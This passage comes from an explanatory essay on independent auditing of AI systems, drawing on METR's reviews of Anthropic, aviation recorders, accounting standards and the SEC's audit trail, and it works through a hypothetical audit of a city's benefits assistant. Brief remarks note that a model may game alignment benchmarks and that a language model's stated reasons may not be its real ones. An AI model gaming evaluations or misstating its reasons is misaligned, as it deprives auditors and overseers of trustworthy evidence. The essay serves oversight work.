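| 1 September, on the model Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, and a few tests over ten working days | Could review and edit METR's draft summary; METR signed off the result |
| 20 October, on misalignment | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
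| 5 November, on automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and did so heavily |

METR (2026) states the September terms at the top of its summary. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over what they published. The misalignment review came out five days later, but its reviewers had taken on the work before the announcement and did not have that access. METR had extensive non-public data for the November reviews and reached a more pointed conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early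 warning threshold.

However, readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could check less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's better access made the public more dependent on its judgement, and so on the conflict-of-interest rules that Bak-Coleman criticises.

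### Fix standards now, or wait?

The best argument for waiting is that nobody knows how to measure the main risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could test, and a model may do well on an alignment benchmark because training taught it to game the benchmark. A standard that required a good score would reward such gaming. Cotra would rather companies published their evidence so that many researchers could debate it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

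But waiting to set firmer rules leaves each developer to settle the terms of its audit in a contract with an auditor of its choice. New York employers had similar freedom to decide whether the hiring law covered them, and most decided that it didn't. Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" from 2028, but few of either exist for frontier safety. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, has made a start by issuing best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators.

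The two sides are mostly worried about different rules. Standards bodies could now set rules on whether an evaluator may negotiate for a job with the company under review, who draws the sample, who may edit the report and how the auditor describes missing evidence, because none of these depends on the science of misalignment. Test methods and danger thresholds should stay provisional, with a deadline for revising them. New York did nearly the reverse when it specified the calculation in detail but left employers to decide whether they had to do it.

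Even the rules that are ready can turn into box-ticking if the questions are too narrow. If the question is "Does anyone on the team also work for the company?", an auditor with a job offer from the company can truthfully answer "No". A broader request, such as "List every job, payment, investment and job discussion involving an AI developer in the past four years", takes longer to answer but makes it much harder to mislead with a truthful answer.

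## What would a complete set of audit resources contain?

Air accident investigators, financial auditors and stock-market regulators have been working out what happened from other people's records for much longer than AI auditors have. All three have methods worth copying, but every method would need changes to fit AI systems.

### Aviation: a list of parameters and an outside investigator

Large airliners carry one recorder for cockpit sounds and another for flight data such as altitude and heading. *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, from the US accident investigator NTSB, explains that both sit where they are most likely to survive a crash.

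US regulations specify what a flight data recorder must capture. eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* lists 91 measurements, called parameters, and requires airliners built after 19 August 2002 to record at least the first 88. It sets a range, accuracy and recording interval for each parameter. The airline must also keep the documents investigators need to convert the stored values into ordinary units.

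The FAA, the US aviation regulator, required flight data recorders to store more parameters because investigations had failed. Its *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) describes accidents involving two Boeing 737s whose recorders held too little about the aircraft's motion and control surfaces for investigators to determine a probable cause. The manufacturer Embraer asked to record either the pilot's input or the position of the control surface, and to derive the other. The FAA refused, partly because derived values may involve too many variables to support a finding about the cause. METR had the same problem with the times it had to estimate after the Hugging Face attack.

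Investigators are also independent of the airline. *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, explains that the country where an accident happens normally runs the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can each send a representative. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, so the report doesn't assign blame.

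In March 2026 ICAO approved a clarification, applicable from November 2028, that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. METR, by contrast, had to ask OpenAI's staff for each dataset. Even in aviation, international rules haven't guaranteed independence. ICAO made the change because some countries had ended investigations early or handed them to other bodies, so final reports were late or never appeared.

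The flight recorder's parameter list is the hardest part to transfer to AI. Altitude and heading mean the same thing on every flight, so a list from 1997 still works. A company may change an AI system's prompt template and model in the same week, and nobody has agreed on what to measure. A compulsory list for AI would have to focus on which version was running and who approved it. Most of the remaining evidence is text, for which a rule can't specify a range or accuracy as it can for altitude.

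Aviation's retention period is too short for AI systems. An airline has to keep only the last 25 hours of flight data, because a crash is obvious and investigators start work at once, but BankGPT's customer complained after 90 days. US aviation agencies also disagree about how much to record. The NTSB has long wanted cockpit video, but the FAA has not required it, citing privacy, security and cost, according to the NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*.

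### Accounting: working papers that a stranger can follow

Financial auditors have to document their own work as well as examine the company's records. For audits of US listed companies, the documentation rules are in *AS 1215*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors. An amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026.

The working papers must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what it found and who reviewed the work. If the auditors checked a sample of cheques, they should record which ones, for example by number. If they checked every 40th invoice, they need only record the source, the starting invoice and the interval. The auditors must also keep significant evidence that contradicts their conclusions and record any disagreement within the team.

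The auditors have 14 days after releasing the report to assemble the final file, and must keep it for seven years. After those 14 days they can't delete anything, but they can add material if they give the date, the reason and the name of whoever prepared it. If the file doesn't show that a test took place, the auditors can't prove it by oral explanation alone.

Most of these rules would work for AI audits with almost no changes. If evaluators had followed them, readers would have had to guess less about evaluations that report a score without identifying the questions. But the rules were written for auditors who can take notes and keep copies, and Illinois will let developers restrict both.

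Repeating a test is also harder with AI than with invoices, because a hosted model may change or disappear during the seven years that the auditor keeps the records. The auditor therefore has to keep the model's actual answers, at least for the sampled items, as well as the instructions for getting them again. If those answers concern people's health or income, the auditor should keep redacted copies, because private conversations would otherwise be stored for years.

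### Securities: one identifier across many firms

US regulators used to combine several audit trails to follow a share order from one firm to another. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) describes this as slow and prone to error. Regulators sometimes couldn't link the records accurately because the sources had no identifying field in common.

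In 2012 the SEC required the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to create the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Exchanges and brokers report each time they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. The central system links their separate order numbers and gives the linked set one identifier. Another identifier lets regulators follow a customer across brokers. An older system, still in use, covers only executed trades, so it can't show spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to mislead others. AI logs that record only completed actions would have a similar gap.

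The CAT took twelve years to complete and cost far more than planned:

| | Expected in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annual volume | 14.6 trillion records | 154 trillion events in 2024 |
| Annual cost | About $55.8 million | Budgets of over $248 million for 2025 and about $156 million for 2026 |

The lower 2026 budget followed a round of cost-cutting. In March 2026 the SEC also allowed the operators to delete data older than three years, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

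The original plan included customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC dropped these in stages and made the change permanent in January 2026. Regulators can still follow a customer's trades by identifier, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is. Some privacy risk remains. One commenter told the SEC that a reply to a single request through the older system could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers.

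On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail and pay for it with public money (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Firms would still report much the same data. The American Securities Association, which had called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", welcomed the proposal.

An order can go through only a few kinds of event, while an AI agent can do anything its tools allow. The agent's records also include long passages of text. The CAT depends on one regulator with authority over every exchange and broker, but the three companies in the flight-booking example might be in three different countries.

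The shared identifier is still worth copying. Companies can keep their own records and pass on a common trace identifier, as in Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, so they don't need a central database.

### The ethical black box

In 2017, the robotics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots that would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that such a device would let investigators discover exactly why a robot had made a wrong decision, and called for a single compulsory standard for driverless cars.

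Five years later, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contained a first draft of an open standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. Data can flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording doesn't affect the robot's behaviour. The draft has fields for motor positions, touch sensors, camera images, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them.

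Nearly all of these fields are optional, presumably because robots have such different parts. A valid operating record could contain only the time, its own size and a checksum, with nothing about what the robot did. The checksum can reveal accidental damage, but it is not cryptographic, so anyone could edit a record and calculate a new checksum. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

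The proposal doesn't seem to have got much further. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) still called it a draft specification, and no final version appears to have followed by December 2026. US rules forbid airlines to fly a large jet without a recorder, but Winfield and colleagues could only hope that manufacturers would build their device and regulators would require it.

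For a language model, the field for reasons would also be less useful than it sounds, because the stated reason may not be the real one.

### An audit file for a city's benefits assistant

Suppose a city has an assistant that tells residents whether they are likely to qualify for a rent subsidy. Residents describe their household, and the assistant answers "likely", "unlikely" or "ask a caseworker". Caseworkers decide the applications. A supplier hosts the language model, and the assistant gets the income limits from a separate rules file.

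On 1 July 2026 the city raises the limits by $300 a month for every household size, but nobody updates the rules file until 09:00 on 15 July. In the meantime, the assistant wrongly answers "unlikely" 130 times. Most of the residents who get this answer never apply, so the caseworkers have no record of them.

For an auditor who arrives in October to examine July to September, a complete file would have eleven items, from an inventory of the system's parts to a template for the final report. The **inventory** would give the version, hash and owner of the model, the prompt template, the rules file (easy to forget because it contains no AI) and the software that connects these parts.

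The **event schema** would use the twelve core fields that Ojewale and colleagues propose. This is one of the wrong answers, with some fields left out:

```
event_id:     ev-048213
timestamp:    2026-07-08T14:22:10
event_type:   EligibilityAnswer
model_id:     supplier-model-2026-05
details:
  template:     P11
  rules_file:   rent-limits-2025
  outcome:      unlikely
  over_limit:   180
  resident:     7c1e…  (keyed hash)
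  transcript:   52ab…  (hash)
```

The assistant calculated that the household earned $180 a month too much, but its income was $120 below the new limit. Recording the difference instead of the income protects the resident's privacy, but an auditor who suspects that the assistant added up the income wrongly will need the transcript.

The **sector profile** would add rules for benefits systems:

| Rule | Problem it addresses |
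|---|---|
| Every answer names the model, template and rules file | Nobody knows which limits the assistant used |
| Every change to these needs an approval that cites the new version, or a waiver of up to 14 days | Staff put an untested version into use |
| A change to the rules file records when the law changed as well as when the file did | The assistant uses old limits |
| A conversation that ends without an answer has its own event | Residents give up and disappear from the records |
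| The city runs 200 fixed test cases every Monday and logs any missed run | The supplier changes the model without notice |

For **integrity receipts**, the city could send the log's size and root hash to outside witnesses every hour. The **evaluation records** would include each Monday's answers and the expected answers. These matter here because the tests on 6 and 13 July both passed against expected answers written using the old limits.

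The **incident file** would connect the reports, the decisions and the repair:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 7 July | A caseworker reports a wrong "unlikely"; the support desk closes the case as a typing error by the resident |
| 14 July | A second caseworker reports the same problem; the support desk links the two cases and finds the old limits |
| 15 July | The city updates the rules file at 09:00 |
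| 22 July | The city writes to the 118 affected residents it can identify |

An **access log** would record who read residents' conversations and why. The SEC has asked for ideas on how to stop an official from using the CAT to monitor someone out of personal or political hostility. A city employee could misuse benefits records in the same way, and the people affected would have much less power to object.

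### Finding the error, and how much to sample

The **query tool** would let the auditor search the events without writing a new program for each city. This query finds the wrong answers:

```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM   events
WHERE  event_type = 'EligibilityAnswer'
AND    timestamp >= '2026-07-01'
AND    rules_file = 'rent-limits-2025'
AND    outcome = 'unlikely'
AND    over_limit <= 300;
```

It returns 130, but an auditor would only think to run it after learning that the limits had changed. The **test procedures** therefore have to work for an auditor who doesn't yet know what went wrong:

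| Question | Records, July to September | Check | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each change match an approval? | 31 changes | All | Software can compare the hashes |
| Were answers of "unlikely" correct? | 7,200 answers | 149 at random | 95% chance of finding an error if 2% are wrong |
| Were they correct just after a change? | About 1,100 answers for 1 to 15 July | 30 at random | 95% chance of finding an error if 10% are wrong |
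| Why did people leave without an answer? | 2,400 conversations | 59 at random | 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 5% |
| Is the trail complete? | 92 days | All | Compare daily totals with the supplier's bill |

The 130 errors make up 1.8% of all the "unlikely" answers, so the random sample of 149 would miss all of them about 6% of the time. They make up 12% of the "unlikely" answers from the first two weeks of July, so a sample of 30 from those weeks would miss all of them only about 2% of the time. Sampling after changes suits AI systems because they change often. But reading 30 answers for each of 31 changes would mean reading 930, so the auditor would have to pick the changes most likely to affect eligibility.

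The auditor would also need a list of changes in the law, because the errors began on a day when nobody changed the system. A correction to the rules file on 15 July ended them. An auditor who sampled only after software changes would have checked the two weeks after that correction and found no errors.

**Practice data** would let auditors test themselves and their tools before they open any real conversations. The file could contain 10,000 invented records with 20 planted faults, such as these:

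| Planted fault | How an auditor could find it |
|---|---|
| The approval cites template P10, but P11 went live | Compare the hashes |
| Somebody deleted the last 40 records | Compare the log with the latest outside receipt |
| The assistant uses old limits after a change in the law | Compare the rules file with the legal date |
| The assistant counts a one-off back payment as monthly income | Read the transcript |

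If an auditor finds 17 of the 20 faults, the score is 85%, but with so few faults the auditor's true rate could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. A second set with no faults would show how often the auditor raises a false alarm. The publisher should keep some sets private, because auditors will soon learn the answers to the public ones.

The **report template** would borrow from accounting by giving evidence against the conclusion its own line:

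| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the assistant apply the correct income limits from 1 July to 30 September 2026? |
| Criteria | The city's published limits |
| Evidence | Software check of all "unlikely" answers; the auditor also drew and read 149 at random and 30 from early July |
| Finding | 130 wrong answers, all before 09:00 on 15 July |
| Contrary evidence | The Monday tests passed on 6 and 13 July, but their expected answers used the old limits |
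| Not examined | Advice by telephone; wrong answers of "likely" |
| Assurance | Reasonable for answers of "unlikely" based on the income limits; none for other advice |

### What exists already

The table shows the nearest resource for each item as of early December 2026. "In use" means that people use the resource for some purpose, though not necessarily to audit a benefits system.

| Item | Purpose | Nearest existing resource | Status |
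|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Identify every part of the system | SPDX and CycloneDX | In use, often incomplete |
| Event schema | Give records the same fields | ISO/IEC 24970's optional data structure; Ojewale and colleagues' core fields | Draft |
| Sector profile | Say what a benefits system must log | prEN 18229-1, which has detailed rules only for biometric identification | Absent |
| Integrity receipts | Reveal later changes to the log | SCITT receipts; Mih's Checkpointed Local Log | In use for signed code; draft for private logs |
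| Evaluation records | Let others check a test result | Inspect logs; Every Eval Ever | In use |
| Incident file | Connect alerts, decisions and evidence | METR's list of what investigators need | Absent as a shared format |
| Access log | Show who read what | Access logs in ordinary databases | In use |
| Query tool | Search the records | Inspect Scout and Docent for transcripts; llm-audit-trail for checking events | In use for transcripts; prototype for events |
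| Test procedures | Set the checks and sample sizes | Dubois and colleagues' steps for analysing logs | Absent for operating records |
| Practice data | Measure how well auditors find faults | METR's MALT; the 44 records in *Reliable Before Profitable* | Prototype |
| Report template | State the finding and how far to trust it | AEF-1's checklist; Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels | Absent as a shared format |

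Four of the eleven items are missing, and none of them needs new technology. People who know the benefits system would have to write the profile, and auditors would have to agree on the procedures and the report. The city could draft its own versions, but a regulator or a group of cities would be a better author, because a second city working alone would probably draft different versions and nobody could compare the two audits.

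The existing resources weren't designed to fit together. An inventory may identify a model by its file hash, an Inspect log by the name in the supplier's interface, and the event trail by the city's version number. The auditor then has the same problem as regulators before the CAT, who had plenty of records but sometimes no shared field to link them. The city could avoid much of this problem by giving each combination of model, template and rules file one identifier and requiring it in every item. For a hosted model, the identifier would cover only what the supplier discloses, so the city would still need its Monday tests.
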